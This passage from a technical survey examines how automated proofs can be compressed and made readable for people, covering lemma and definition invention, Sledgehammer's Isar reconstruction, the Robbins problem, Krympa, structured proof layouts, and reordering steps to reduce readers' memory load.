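Another approach is to look for parts that recur within a proof or across many proofs. *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)* (Wernhard, 2026) applies this approach to condensed detachment proofs. A proof's compacted size, which counts each distinct subproof only once, can be far smaller than its tree size. The theorem `peano3` in Metamath's main library has a tree size of about 2.53 × 10²² and a compacted size of 3,647.

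To estimate how much a particular subproof contributes, suppose it has s steps of its own and the proof refers to it r times. Writing it once instead of r times saves

(r − 1) × s

steps. Research on compressing trees calls this kind of quantity a save-value. It resembles Aryal's inequality for lemmas in Lean, except that it ignores the cost of stating the lemma and citing it.

A program that scores candidate lemmas one at a time can underestimate how much a set of lemmas that build on each other shortens a proof. Wernhard gives a proof with tree size 7 that contains the subproof `D11` and a second subproof built from it. Each has one step of its own, and the proof refers to each twice, so each has a save-value of 1. But removing both names adds three steps, lengthening the proof from four to seven, because every copy of the second subproof then needs its own copy of the first.

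Wernhard adds combinators, symbols for ways of combining functions, to capture patterns that recur without being identical. The combinator **B** represents applying one function and then another. Suppose a proof uses the axiom x → (y → x) six times in a row, each time adding an unnecessary assumption to the front of a formula. No compound subproof occurs twice, so the compacted size is 6. With **B**, the proof can include a lemma that adds two assumptions at once, x → (y → (z → x)), and use it three times, reducing the compacted size to 5. Combinators can sometimes make proofs exponentially smaller.

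A definition shortens the formulas in a proof, whereas a lemma shortens the chain of steps. *Automated Proof Compression by Invention of New Definitions* (Jiří Vyskočil, David Stanovský and Josef Urban, 2010) presents a method that shortens formulas by introducing new symbols as abbreviations for terms.

In group theory, the expression x⁻¹ · y⁻¹ · x · y contains nine symbols if each variable, inverse and product counts as one. Writing it as c(x, y) takes three, so each use saves six. The definition takes 13 symbols, so the name shortens the proof only if it is used at least three times. Mathematicians call this expression the commutator because it measures how far x and y are from commuting. But naming the fragment x⁻¹ · y⁻¹ · x also saves symbols, and if the fragment occurs often enough, a program that only counts symbols will name that instead.

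### Would a mathematician state these lemmas?

Hetzl and colleagues simplify their lemmas partly because they expect people to read them, but they did not test the simplified lemmas on readers. They do list the lemmas that their program found in five small proofs, which gives some idea of the lemmas' quality.

One of the best lemmas comes from a proof that f(4) = 4, where f(0) = 0 and f(x + 1) = f(x) + 1. The program found the lemma that if f(x) = x, then f(x + 1) = x + 1. The proof with this lemma had 45% as many inferences as the original. A mathematician would state the same lemma, but would use it as the main step of an induction to show that f(x) = x for every x. The program's proof applies it only enough times to reach 4.

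In another example, the program's lemma is less natural. The task is to prove P(8, 8) from P(0, 0), using one rule that increases the first number by one and another that increases the second by one. The obvious lemma is that P(x, x) implies P(x + 1, x + 1), but the program chose the lemma that P(x, x) implies P(x + 2, x + 2). The obvious lemma needs two rule instances to prove and eight uses, a total of 10. The program's lemma needs four instances and four uses, a total of 8. If the goal were P(4, 4), both totals would be 6.

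The same is true of the lemma that P(x) implies P(x + 3). The 3 appears only because it is the square root of 9. If the goal were P(16), the best single lemma would be that P(x) implies P(x + 4). Compressing one proof therefore tends to produce lemmas that fit the size of that theorem. Mathematicians usually want lemmas that are also useful elsewhere, and compressing many proofs together comes closer to that aim.

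Wernhard tests this idea against a human-written library. He hypothesizes that a formula is a valuable lemma if its proof makes a whole collection of other proofs much shorter. He took 1,374 theorems of propositional logic from Metamath's main library and checked how many his programs could generate from the axioms without being given those theorems as targets.

Generating proofs in order of size, with simple limits such as a maximum formula length, produced 554 of the theorems, or 40%. Adding lemmas found by compression, as well as combinators, produced another 180 and brought the total to 53%. Compression helped find statements that people had chosen to record, but most of the matches were found without it.

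Wernhard mainly measured how many of the library's theorems appeared in the output, and paid less attention to how many other formulas did. A program that generates enough formulas will match many theorems even if it can't tell which are worth stating. He also rewrote the theorems using only "implies" and "not" before comparing them, so "φ and ψ" became "not (φ implies not ψ)". A match therefore doesn't mean that the program produced a statement in the form that a reader would see.

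The lemmas helped other provers. With them, Vampire solved 94% of the problems instead of 74%, and leanCoP, which is unrelated to Lean, solved 44% instead of 7%. Provers like leanCoP don't reuse a result in a new setting once they have proved it, which may be one reason it gained so much. The lemmas supply that reuse, but human readers may not need it in the same way.

An earlier project tried to learn directly from the lemmas that people choose. In *REFACTOR*, Jin Peng Zhou, Yuhuai Wu and colleagues took proofs from Metamath, replaced a lemma with its own proof, and trained a neural network to pick out the inserted steps. On proofs it had not seen, the network recovered 19.6% of the lemmas that people had used. Zhou and colleagues also used it to extract 16 new theorems from the existing library. After they rewrote the library's proofs to use these theorems, each one occurred 733.5 times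 on average.

The new theorems were therefore very good at shortening proofs, although the library's human contributors had not included them. The contributors may have overlooked them or thought them too minor to name, and the number of uses doesn't show which. Matching the library is also only indirect evidence about readers. A match shows that a person thought a statement worth recording, but not that citing it makes a proof easier to understand.

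## Can the output of an automated prover be turned into an argument people can read?

A program can usually turn a prover's output into a series of true statements, each of which follows from earlier ones. This series is easier to read than the original output, but it is often not the argument a person would have given. Much of the difficulty comes from how the strongest provers search.

### Proof by refutation

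Provers such as Vampire and E add the negation of the goal to the assumptions and look for a contradiction. They first rewrite everything as clauses. A clause is a list of alternatives joined by "or" that holds for every value of its variables. Clauses have no "there exists", so the prover introduces a name for each thing that is supposed to exist. It then combines clauses, adding each result to its stock, until it derives a contradiction.

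The classic rule for combining clauses is resolution, which Robinson introduced in 1965. It lets a prover infer "Q or R" from "P or Q" and "not P or R", because Q must hold if P is false and R must hold if P is true. If the clauses contain variables, the prover first finds the most general substitution that makes the two copies of P match, as in condensed detachment. Superposition extends the idea to equations. If one clause contains t = t′ and another contains t, the prover can replace t with t′ in the second.

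Blanchette, Böhme and colleagues, in *Semi-intelligible Isar Proofs from Machine-Generated Proofs*, give an example of turning prover output into a readable argument. It uses a switch with two states, on and off, and a function "flip" that swaps them. The goal is to prove that flip(x) never equals x. Vampire's proof has 26 lines, of which six list the inputs and twelve put them into clause form. The other eight, tidied slightly, form the argument, which starts by assuming flip(s) = s for some state s.

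| Line | Clause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | on = s, or off = s | there are only two states |
| 2 | flip(on) = on, or off = s | line 1 and the assumption |
| 3 | off = on, or off = s | flip(on) = off |
| 4 | off = s | on and off differ |
| 5 | flip(off) = off | line 4 and the assumption |
| 6 | off = on | flip(off) = on |
| 7 | contradiction | on and off differ |

A person would say that on flips to off and off flips to on, so neither flips to itself. The refutation contains both cases, but they are hard to see. Lines 2 and 3 deal with "on" but also include the words "or off = s", which mean that the other case is still open. The name s stands for a state that doesn't exist, and line 4 is true only under an assumption that turns out to be false. Some lines of a refutation are theorems and others depend on the negated goal, and a reader has to keep track of which are which. Blanchette and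 colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to this mixture.

### Turning the proof around

Blanchette and colleagues describe how Sledgehammer, a tool in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, repairs such proofs. Sledgehammer sends a goal to several outside provers along with hundreds of facts from Isabelle's libraries. In a 2010 test, three provers given two minutes each solved 48% of 1,240 goals, according to *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013).

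Isabelle rebuilds each proof from its own basic steps to guard against bugs in the outside provers. The quick way is to give `metis`, a small prover inside Isabelle, the names of the facts used and have it search for the proof again. This gives a one-line proof that doesn't show the reader why the result holds, and sometimes `metis` can't find it. Sledgehammer can then write a longer proof in Isar, Isabelle's declarative language.

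To turn a refutation into a direct proof, the program marks every line that depends on the negated goal. It replaces each marked line with its negation and reverses the steps between them. If B followed from A and a library fact in the refutation, then "not A" follows from "not B" and the same fact in the new proof. The reversed proof starts where the contradiction was and ends at the goal.

Reversing a refutation into a direct proof creates case distinctions. Suppose the negated goal led to A and to B, which cannot both hold. The direct proof then uses the fact that A fails or B fails, and derives the goal in each case. If the two cases share their last few steps, a naive reversal copies those steps into both, and with repeated splits the proof can grow exponentially. The program avoids this by including in each case only the steps specific to it, then rejoining the cases for the shared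 steps. Each step of the refutation therefore appears once, and the only additions are short steps that justify the case distinctions.

For the switch, the final Isar proof has two steps:

```
have Off ≠ flip Off by (metis flip.simps(2) state.distinct(1))
thus flip s ≠ s by (metis flip.simps(1) state.distinct(1) state.exhaust)
```

This is much better than 26 lines, but the "off" case has its own line while the "on" case is hidden in the justification of the last line. Blanchette and colleagues remark that a person would probably have treated the two cases separately.

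The prover's made-up names also need undoing. A prover turns "for every x there is a y such that P(x, y)" into P(x, y(x)), where y is a function that nobody defined. The Isar proof introduces the function openly, with a command that means "obtain a y such that", but this doesn't make the function meaningful. One generated proof uses a function `mm` of two sets and is hard to follow until one notices that `mm C D` is some member of C that is not in D, if there is one.

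### What the program optimises

Sledgehammer runs each step of the Isar proof before displaying it. It tries alternatives to `metis`, such as a procedure for linear arithmetic, and removes facts the step doesn't need. Then it merges steps: if only one later step uses a claim, it tries to drop the claim and prove the later step directly. It keeps the merger if the new step takes at most 50% longer to check than the two old ones together. It starts with the claims whose formulas are longest, because they clutter the page most. In one example, merging cut a proof from 54 steps to 29 and reduced Isabelle's checking time by nearly half a second.

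These choices are all structural. Reversal uses only the record of which line depends on which, not the content of the formulas. Merging relies on the number of uses, the length of formulas and the time a computer takes. The reason Blanchette and colleagues give is that intelligibility is "in the eye of the beholder", while speed can be measured exactly.

The merging rule makes proofs harder to read because it targets claims that the proof uses only once. Most cuts in Mathlib are of this kind, so Sledgehammer would try to delete many of the steps that human authors write. Checking time is also a poor guide to human effort. The "on" case above was merged into the last line because `metis` could handle it quickly, even though it contained half the argument. Users who want to study a proof can limit the number of mergers.

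Blanchette and colleagues tested the system on 2,461 goals with seven provers, which had 30 seconds per goal and found 7,893 proofs between them.

| How Isabelle rebuilt the proof | Proofs |
|---|---|
| One line | 7,734 |
| Isar proof, after one line failed | 104 |
| Not rebuilt | 55 |

The Isar proofs worked in about two-thirds of the cases where the one-line method failed, which brought the total to 99.3%. These figures show that Isabelle accepts the proofs. The evidence on readability is much thinner. It consists of remarks from users, some of whom switched the feature on to understand a proof, and a handful of examples chosen to show both good and bad results. One of the bad ones includes the claim that either n − n is less than the length of a certain list or n < n. Blanchette put that proof into his own work unchanged, and a month later Sledgehammer found a one-line replacement.

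*Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (2025) describes an extension, included in Isabelle since the 2025 version, that recovers the values the prover substituted for the variables in each fact. A step that cites "x + y = y + x" could then cite the case where x is a and y is b + c, so the reader would see how the proof uses the fact. The extension is meant to make proofs faster to check, simpler and easier to read.

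### The Robbins problem

For most Isabelle users, the proof matters less than the fact that there is one. The opposite was true of the Robbins problem. In the early 1930s, E. V. Huntington proposed several sets of axioms for Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Herbert Robbins changed one of the axioms and asked whether the new set was equivalent. With + for "or" and n for "not", his axiom is

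n(n(n(y) + x) + n(x + y)) = x,

and the other axioms say that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter. The question stayed open for six decades. As McCune (1996) reports in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, it was his program EQP that found the proof. The search took about a week.

People had already worked out part of the proof. In the early 1980s, Steve Winker proved that a Robbins algebra is Boolean if it contains elements C and D such that n(C + D) = n(C). McCune's *Robbins Algebra Lemmas* (1996) sets out the three lemmas behind this result, each using the one before. EQP completed the proof by deriving from the axioms that such C and D exist.

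McCune began the rewriting. His later *Solution of the Robbins Problem* proves the stronger fact that some C and D satisfy C + D = C, which makes the last of Winker's three lemmas unnecessary, and its proofs are simpler. McCune's other prover, Otter, produced a proof using EQP's as a guide. A guide to the solution in Mathesis Universalis (1997) lists a version of Otter's proof by ILF, a system for presenting machine proofs. *Robbins Algebras vs. Boolean Algebras* (Grabowski, 2001) rebuilds the argument in the proof assistant Mizar from the work of McCune, Huntington and Dahn. *A Complete Proof of the Robbins Conjecture* (Wampler-Doty, 2026) gives an Isabelle version based on a 2003 account by A. Mann.

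*The Robbins problem*, a paper on computer proofs and human proofs, makes the most ambitious claim about readability. It argues that people can fill in and understand the computer's proof. It makes this easier by changing the notation for Boolean algebra, which a program that only shortens or reorders proofs would not do.

Ganesalingam and Gowers (2013), in *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output*, are less optimistic about proofs of this type. Their example is the Robbins proof, whose steps seem somewhat arbitrary, with no sign along the way that the search is getting closer. They allow that someone may one day find a more conceptual argument. The two views are compatible if understanding a proof can mean checking every step, because a person can do that without knowing why anyone would have tried those steps.

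### A prover designed to be read

Ganesalingam and Gowers think that most proofs by mathematicians have a story, usually about a main difficulty and how to get around it. So they designed a prover to work in a human way from the start, rather than repairing its output afterwards.

Converting a formal proof into English doesn't by itself make it readable. A 1987 system by Felty and Miller turned a formal proof that there are infinitely many primes into sentences. The resulting text repeatedly justifies steps "by modus ponens", which no mathematician would write, because the system translated every logical step whether or not a reader needed it.

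An example about groups shows what Ganesalingam and Gowers mean by working in a human way. Suppose a set S of elements of a group contains xy⁻¹ whenever it contains x and y, and we want to show that if b is in S, then so is b⁻¹. A program from the 1970s, by Reiter, looked for x and y in S with xy⁻¹ = b⁻¹. It tried x = b and y = b, which would require bb⁻¹ = b⁻¹. It tested that equation in a small group, found it false, and backtracked. A person might notice instead that b is the only known member of S, so there is only one way to use the assumption. This puts bb⁻¹, which is the identity e, in S, and then eb⁻¹ = b⁻¹. Ganesalingam and Gowers draw a general habit from this, which is to apply an assumption that looks essential when there is only one way to apply it.

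Their program handles what they call routine problems, which a good mathematician typically solves easily and without backtracking. They therefore ban backtracking, along with anything else a good mathematician wouldn't do. The text follows the program's steps in the order it took them. In one sample, the program shows that if f never sends two elements to the same place, then anything in both f(A) and f(B) is in f(A ∩ B). It takes an element x of both sets, finds y in A and z in B that f sends to x, and concludes that y = z. It then states what it is looking for and finds that y works.

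The program thus follows human habits in its choice of moves, the order of its text and its ban on search. The tradeoff is that it solves only elementary problems, mostly about metric spaces (sets with a notion of distance), all within reach of earlier provers. Its proofs have no formal guarantee of correctness, and Ganesalingam and Gowers accept them if a mathematician reading them would.

They tested whether people could tell the program's write-ups from those of human mathematicians. This is a demanding test of style, and a proof that reads like raw Vampire output would fail it. But it doesn't measure what readers learn. Human write-ups can be confusing, and a program that imitated a confusing one perfectly would pass.

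### Vampire's proofs in the Equational Theories Project

The Equational Theories Project, which Terence Tao launched in September 2024, brought the conversion problem back on a large scale. It studies magmas, which are sets with one operation ◇ that combines two elements and need not obey any rules. In *The Equational Theories Project*, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) list 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times and settle in Lean all 22,028,942 possible implications between them. About 8.2 million are true, but only 10,657 of these needed their own proofs, because the rest follow by combining others.

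Provers did much of this work, and the project wrote code that converts Vampire's proofs into Lean. *Lattice of 456 semigroup varieties from equations of order up to 4* (2026) reuses that code. Lean can check the converted proofs, but people had to make them readable separately, and they did so for selected cases. For example, the law x = (y ◇ x) ◇ ((x ◇ z) ◇ z) implies that the magma has only one element. Every known proof of this came from a computer, and participants reworked one until a person could read it.

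Vampire's proof of another implication, from law 650 to law 448, took 62 steps, and Tao challenged people to find a better one by any means. *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)* (Kondylidou, Blanchette and Heule, 2026) responds with a program called Krympa. It converts Vampire's proof into a direct proof and treats each intermediate statement as a possible lemma. It then uses Vampire and another prover, Twee, to prove each lemma again, from the axiom alone, with the help of earlier lemmas, or in a more general form. It assembles the pieces into the shortest proof it can find. The result has 20 steps, whereas Twee alone needed 137.

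Others reached similar lengths by combining hand and machine work. Michael Kinyon found a 24-step proof with Prover9. He says in the Lean community (2025) discussion of the challenge that he started from scratch and didn't look at Vampire's proof. Bruno Le Floch's proof has 14 rewriting steps plus some extra reasoning, and he was turning his Lean version into ordinary mathematical text.

On 117 problems whose original proofs had at least 15 steps, Krympa's best setting reduced the average from 26.3 steps to 11.4. The largest reduction, from 151 steps to 10, allows a closer look at what shortening does for a reader. The law is x = y ◇ ((z ◇ x) ◇ (y ◇ x)), and the goal is x ◇ x = (y ◇ (z ◇ x)) ◇ x. In three steps, Krympa's proof derives two useful rules:

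- Rule A: (x ◇ y) ◇ (z ◇ y) = z ◇ (y ◇ y)
- Rule B: y = x ◇ (x ◇ (y ◇ y))

The other seven steps form a single chain of equations from one side of the goal to the other, and the longest expression in the chain has 16 letters. These steps are far easier to follow when arranged differently. We write t for y ◇ (z ◇ x).

1. (x ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ x) = z ◇ (z ◇ x), by rules B, A and B.
2. t ◇ (z ◇ (z ◇ x)) = x, by rule A twice and then rule B.
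3. Rule B gives x ◇ x = t ◇ (t ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ x))). By line 1 this is t ◇ (t ◇ (z ◇ (z ◇ x))), and by line 2 that is t ◇ x, which is the goal.

Both versions have the same number of rewriting steps, so counting steps can't distinguish them. The improvement comes from a name and two intermediate claims that the proof uses once each. Still, nobody would want to reorganise the 151-step proof this way, so the shortening came first.

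### Restatement by a language model

A language model can also rewrite a formal proof as prose. Unlike a structural method, it has learned from a great deal of mathematics that people wrote for each other. It can describe the switch proof as a check of two cases, or say that `mm C D` is a member of C outside D. It can skip a routine step, point out the difficult one, and regroup a chain of equations around a named expression. Sledgehammer's reversal can do none of this, because it uses only the dependencies between lines.

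The drawback is that Lean checks the formal proof and not the prose. Suppose a restatement of the proof above justified a step by swapping the two sides of a product. The law doesn't allow this swap. For example, if x ◇ y is always y, the law holds, but x ◇ y and y ◇ x differ whenever x and y do. Many readers would accept the step anyway, because addition and multiplication allow it. The explanation would be wrong, even though the theorem is true and Lean's check is valid.

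A restatement can also be correct but unfaithful to the formal proof. If the theorem is familiar, a model may give the textbook argument instead. That does little harm to a reader who only wants to understand the theorem, but it misleads one who wants to know how this particular proof works, for example because she suspects a mistake in the assumptions. Ganesalingam and Gowers foresaw a version of this problem. They pointed out that a pleasant write-up could hide the completely alien process by which a program found a proof. For that reason they required their own program's text to follow its actual steps, but nothing forces a language model's restatement to do the same.

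Translating the prose back into Lean can close part of the gap. Each intermediate claim becomes a `have` step, which Lean tries to prove from the claims before it. In the discussion of his challenge, Tao mentions three ways of using AI tools to translate proofs in this direction. A false claim such as the swap above would fail. Remarks like "the key idea is" or "the rest is routine" would go unchecked because they have no formal counterpart. They are also the part of the prose that a structural method could not have written. The reader has to rely on the model's judgement for these remarks, and Kumar and Garrabrant's warning applies if the model was trained partly on readers' approval.

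## Can rules of order and layout make a proof easier to follow?

Rules of order and layout change how a proof presents its steps but not the steps themselves. They can make an individual proof much easier to follow. Regrouping Krympa's chain of equations, for example, did this without removing any rewriting steps. Some of these rules are advice to human authors, and others are measures that a program can optimise.

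### Stating the claims

Isabelle accepts proofs in two styles. As a command script, a proof that a × b is even when b is even can look like this:

```
apply (erule evenE)
apply simp
done
```

No line contains a formula, so a reader without Isabelle has to work out what each command does. In the declarative language Isar, the same argument has this outline, with the justification of each step left out:

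```
proof -
  assume "even b"
  then obtain k where "b = k + k"
  then have "a * b = a * k + a * k"
  then show "even (a * b)"
qed
```

Pak (2014), in *Improving legibility of natural deduction proofs is not trivial*, traces such constructions to the proof assistant Mizar, which took them from natural deduction. Several other systems later copied them. Mizar marks a conclusion with `thus` where Isar has `show`, and its logical symbols are plain English words.

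The case for this style depends on who reads proof scripts. Pak points out that newcomers use existing libraries as tutorials, experienced authors adapt old proofs to get stronger theorems, and more than 40% of the scripts in Mizar's library have more than one author. *A TLA+ Proof System* (2008) similarly describes a proof language for TLA+, a formal language for reasoning about algorithms, that is meant to be easy to read for someone who has no idea how the checker works.

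Familiar words and symbols can still be ambiguous. Mizar's library defines or redefines * more than 130 times and + more than 160 times, and Pak says that even authors can have trouble recognising which version they have used.

Mizar also has a tool that finds steps the checker doesn't need. Deleting them shortens the script, but Pak warns that a step the machine doesn't need can be crucial for a person to understand the idea. Mizar's developers therefore let the proof's author decide, whereas Sledgehammer merges steps automatically.

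### Lamport's numbered steps

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport wanted proofs to show their structure as well as their claims. In his note on *How to Write a Proof*, his first paper on the subject, he recalls writing proofs as sequences of lemmas and losing track of what he had proved. Programmers handle complexity with hierarchy, so he tried the same with proofs.

Lamport (2011), in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, demonstrates the method on a four-sentence proof from Michael Spivak's textbook *Calculus*. The theorem says that if the derivative f′ is positive throughout an interval I, then f is increasing on I. A slightly condensed version in Lamport's layout looks like this:

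```
1. It is enough to take points a and b of I with a < b
   and prove f(a) < f(b).
     Proof: definition of "increasing".
2. At some x between a and b, the slope f′(x) equals
   (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a).
     2.1. f has a derivative at every point of [a, b].
            Proof: a and b are in I, and f is differentiable on I.
     2.2. f is continuous on [a, b].
            Proof: 2.1; differentiable functions are continuous.
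     2.3. Q.E.D.
            Proof: 2.1, 2.2 and the Mean Value Theorem.
3. (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a) > 0.
     Proof: 2, since f′ is positive on I.
4. Q.E.D.
     Proof: b − a > 0 by 1, so f(b) − f(a) > 0 by 3.
            By 1, this is enough.
```

"Q.E.D." stands for whatever the current level has to prove. Lamport's reasons for the format are structure and naming. In a prose proof, a sentence may state a new fact or justify the previous one, and the reader often can't tell which without reading on. In Lamport's format, the layout shows the role of each statement, and the numbers show which facts it uses.

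The layout also exposed gaps in Spivak's proof. Spivak begins by taking two points a and b in the interval. Read literally, this means that the interval contains two points, but his definition allows an interval with one point or none. Spivak also never explains why a result about a and b establishes the theorem. Lamport's rule that every level must end by proving its own goal makes this omission obvious, and step 1 repairs it. Substep 2.2 fills another gap by establishing that the function is continuous, which the Mean Value Theorem requires.

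Lamport's first structured version of Spivak's proof took up about 40% more vertical space than the original. He argues that the extra length is little burden, because a reader can read the top-level steps and skip the rest. He recommends roughly 4 to 10 steps per level. He thinks the usual alternative, turning each detail into a separate lemma, would make the interesting results hard to find. *TLA+ Proofs* (2012) describes an editor that shows or hides each subproof, so that any step with its own subproof can serve as a lemma without being moved out of the proof.

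Lamport says the right amount of detail depends on how experienced the reader is. This is a problem for any measure that ignores the reader. A hierarchical proof offers a way around it. Each reader can stop opening lower levels once she is satisfied, so the author doesn't have to guess how much detail to include.

One referee of a long and very detailed proof called the style tedious and complained that it didn't separate trivial manipulations from surprising ones. Another referee, reading the same proofs from the top down, found the hierarchy very helpful. The first complaint is fair, because the numbering shows which steps depend on which but gives a routine step the same prominence as the key idea. Lamport suggests putting a short sketch before the proof at any level where it would help. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022) suggests replacing the lower levels with sketches in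 the short version of a proof, and notes that a single file can produce both the short and full versions.

Lamport dismisses the objections he hears at lectures as essentially emotional, including the objection that structured proofs don't explain why a theorem is true. He replies that ordinary proofs don't explain it either. Others have made a similar point more carefully. *Equivalence is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that a good proof for people creates the right images in the reader's mind, and that authors should keep this separate from computer checking. *Argumentation theory for mathematical argument* (2018) accepts that the structured format helps expose errors, but not that it necessarily makes proofs easier to read.

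Lamport's evidence comes mostly from twenty years of his own experience, and it better supports the claim that his method catches errors than the claim that it helps readers understand proofs. His note on *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* reports that the mathematicians who heard the talk were open to his ideas but not ready to try them.

### Leron's levels

Uri Leron proposed a different kind of structured proof in 1983, aimed mainly at students. In *Comprehending Structured Proofs* (2014), Fuller, Weber and colleagues explain that its top level summarises the main ideas, the next level describes how to carry out each one, and lower levels fill in the details. Between levels there may be an "elevator", a passage that explains why the proof proceeds as it does.

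Leron's example was the theorem that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, such as 3, 7 and 11. One way to arrange a proof in his manner is:

- **Level 1.** Suppose there are only finitely many such primes, and list them all. We will find a number M that has a prime factor of this kind that isn't on the list, which is a contradiction.
- **Elevator.** What should M be? If M is one less than a multiple of every listed prime, none of them divides it. M also needs a prime factor of the right kind. Numbers that leave remainder 1 have a product that leaves remainder 1, so it is enough for M to leave remainder 3.
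- **Level 2.** Let M be 4 times the product of the listed primes, minus 1. M leaves remainder 3, so it is odd and its prime factors can't all leave remainder 1. At least one therefore leaves remainder 3. This prime isn't on the list, because a listed prime would divide both M and M + 1.

A conventional proof might start by defining M and show later why that choice works. Lamport's numbering alone wouldn't help, since it justifies each claim about M but not the decision to consider M. The elevator gives the reason for considering M. It lengthens the proof without proving anything, so a measure of length would penalize it.

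The main argument for working from the top down is that it gives the reader less to think about at one time. In a post on a site about Edsger Dijkstra, egdaylight describes advice that Dijkstra and Netty van Gasteren gave in 1981. They recommended stating and using a lemma before proving it, because the proof is an "unnecessary burden" to someone studying how the lemma is used, and postponing each definition until the reader needs it.

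Leron admitted that he knew of no way to prove or disprove his claims for the format, and later comprehension tests gave mixed results. Many of the students Fuller and colleagues interviewed complained that the proofs "jumped around" and made them scan different parts to put the information together.

That complaint describes a drawback of any hierarchy. In the proof about increasing functions, step 3 uses step 2, but three substeps lie between them. Editing software can hide the substeps and bring the two steps together, but a printed page can't.

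### Keeping facts close to their use

Pak's measures start from Behaghel's First Law, the linguistic principle that things that belong together in thought should also be close together in the text. Pak connects it to working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. A reader probably still remembers the previous line, so a step that uses it should be easier to follow than one that relies only on distant lines.

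He represents a proof as a graph, with a point for each step and an arrow from each fact to every step that uses it. The steps can go in any order that puts each fact before the steps that use it. In Mizar and Isar, the word `then` marks a step that uses the line directly above, and a fact used only in this way needs no label. The Isar outline above is an unbroken chain of such steps.

Pak considers five ways to improve the order:

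- maximise the number of `then` steps
- minimise the number of references between different chains of `then` steps
- minimise the longest distance between a fact and a use of it
- minimise the sum of all these distances
- minimise the number of labels

Pak illustrates them with a 17-step Mizar proof that (a · b)⁻¹ = a⁻¹ · b⁻¹ for nonzero elements of a field, a number system with division. In the badly ordered version, only one step uses the line just above it. The graph allows 359,598 orders, and Pak compares all of them. The table gives the figures for the order he displays, the best possible figures, and the best figures among the 128 orders that keep the longest distance as short as possible. The entries in the last two columns can come from different orders.

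| Measure | Pak's displayed order | Best of all orders | Best if the longest distance is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `then` steps | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| References between chains | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Longest distance | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Sum of distances | 38 | 38 | 39 |
| Labels | 4 | 3 | 6 |

No order is best on every measure. Pak suggests ranking the criteria, but the ranking has to be based on something other than the measures, and a reader's needs would be an obvious choice.

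Comparing every order is practical for 17 steps but not for hundreds. Pak proves that all five problems are NP-complete in general. Checking whether a given order meets a target is quick, but a quick method that always finds such an order would also solve a large family of other problems for which no quick method is known. The problem for the number of `then` steps is NP-complete even if no step uses, or is used by, more than two others.

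His short argument about labels relies on a known hard problem called vertex cover. In a network of towns joined by roads, the problem is to choose as few towns as possible so that every road has a chosen town on at least one end. Each town v gets two steps in a proof, a claim v₀ and a step v₁ that uses it. If a road joins towns u and v, then u₀ must come before v₁ and v₀ before u₁, for example because each later step mentions a variable that the earlier one introduces.

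The claim v₀ needs no label only if v₁ comes immediately after it. Suppose a road joins towns u and v, neither town needs a label, and v's pair comes first. Then v₁ comes before u₀, which breaks the road's rule that u₀ must come before v₁. So at least one end of every road needs a label, and the labelled towns form a vertex cover. Any vertex cover also gives an order in which only its towns need labels. A program that could always find an order with the fewest labels would therefore solve vertex cover.

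This argument fails in Mizar because its syntax requires a label on any step that introduces a variable and whose claim is cited later, whatever the order of the steps. The claims that made the construction difficult therefore always have labels, and Pak shows that a program can minimize the number of labels in polynomial time.

The hardness results imply that, if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can always find the best order, though one could still find useful approximations. Pak had already built tools for Mizar that use greedy algorithms, which make the best available choice at each point, and he reports that Mizar authors have recognised the tools' effect.

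None of this establishes that readers benefit. The 2014 paper's case for closeness rests on Behaghel's law and general research on memory. Pak and Schubert (2016) studied step order with human subjects in *The impact of proof steps sequence on proof readability*.

### Reading as a pebbling game

In *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory*, Lindsay, Kaliszyk and Rizkallah (2026) measure how many facts a reader has to remember at each point in a proof. They compare a proof to a lecture in which the speaker writes each result on a chalkboard and wipes it off after its last use. The audience can become overwhelmed if the board is always cluttered.

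The formal version is a pebbling game on the proof's graph. Placing a pebble on a step means deriving its fact and keeping it in memory. Each step receives a pebble once, and only when all the facts it uses have pebbles. In the version that Lindsay and colleagues use, a pebble disappears as soon as every step that needs its fact is done. Peak memory is the largest number of pebbles on the graph at any time. Cumulative memory is the sum of the pebble counts after every move.

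Their example has five steps. A, B and C are given facts, D follows from B and C, and E follows from A and D. For instance, if A is q, B is p, and C is p → (q → r), then D is q → r and E is r.

| Move | Order A, B, C, D, E | Facts in memory | Order B, C, D, A, E | Facts in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | B | 1 |
| 2 | A, B | 2 | B, C | 2 |
| 3 | A, B, C | 3 | D | 1 |
| 4 | A, D | 2 | D, A | 2 |
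| 5 | E | 1 | E | 1 |
| **Peak** | | **3** | | **2** |
| **Cumulative** | | **9** | | **7** |

In the first order, the reader has to remember A while working through B, C and D, which don't depend on it. The second order introduces A just before E uses it. Both orders have two `then` steps, D and E, so counting `then` steps doesn't distinguish them.

If every fact in a proof is used exactly once, cumulative memory equals Pak's sum of distances plus one for the conclusion. Here the distances total 8 in the first order and 6 in the second. If a fact has several uses, Pak's sum includes the distance to each of them, whereas cumulative memory includes only the distance to the last. Every fact is used exactly once in 29,338 of the 47,248 proofs (62%) in Metamath's set theory library, so the two measures rank the possible orders of those proofs identically.

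Finding the best order by brute force is again infeasible for larger proofs, so Lindsay and colleagues use quick rules. Their program works back from the conclusion and finishes one branch of the proof before starting another. The main rule is to do the branch that needs more memory first. In the example, the branch ending in D needs 2 pebbles and the branch with A alone needs 1. If D's branch goes first, its result uses one pebble while A uses another, so the peak is 2. If A goes first, it uses one pebble while D's branch needs two more, so the peak is 3. The rule always gives the lowest possible peak when each fact is used only once.

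The original proof of `prmunb`, which says that there is no largest prime, introduces a fact called `nnnn0` at step 1 and does not use it until step 48. The program moves that fact to step 47. The full reordering reduces the proof's peak memory from 9 to 6 and its cumulative memory from 224 to 137.

The table gives the results for the whole library, using the memory rule with ties broken by a similar rule for cumulative memory.

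| | Every fact has one use | Some facts have several uses |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 29,338 | 17,910 |
| Mean reduction in peak memory | 12% | 24% |
| Median reduction in peak memory | 0% | 24% |
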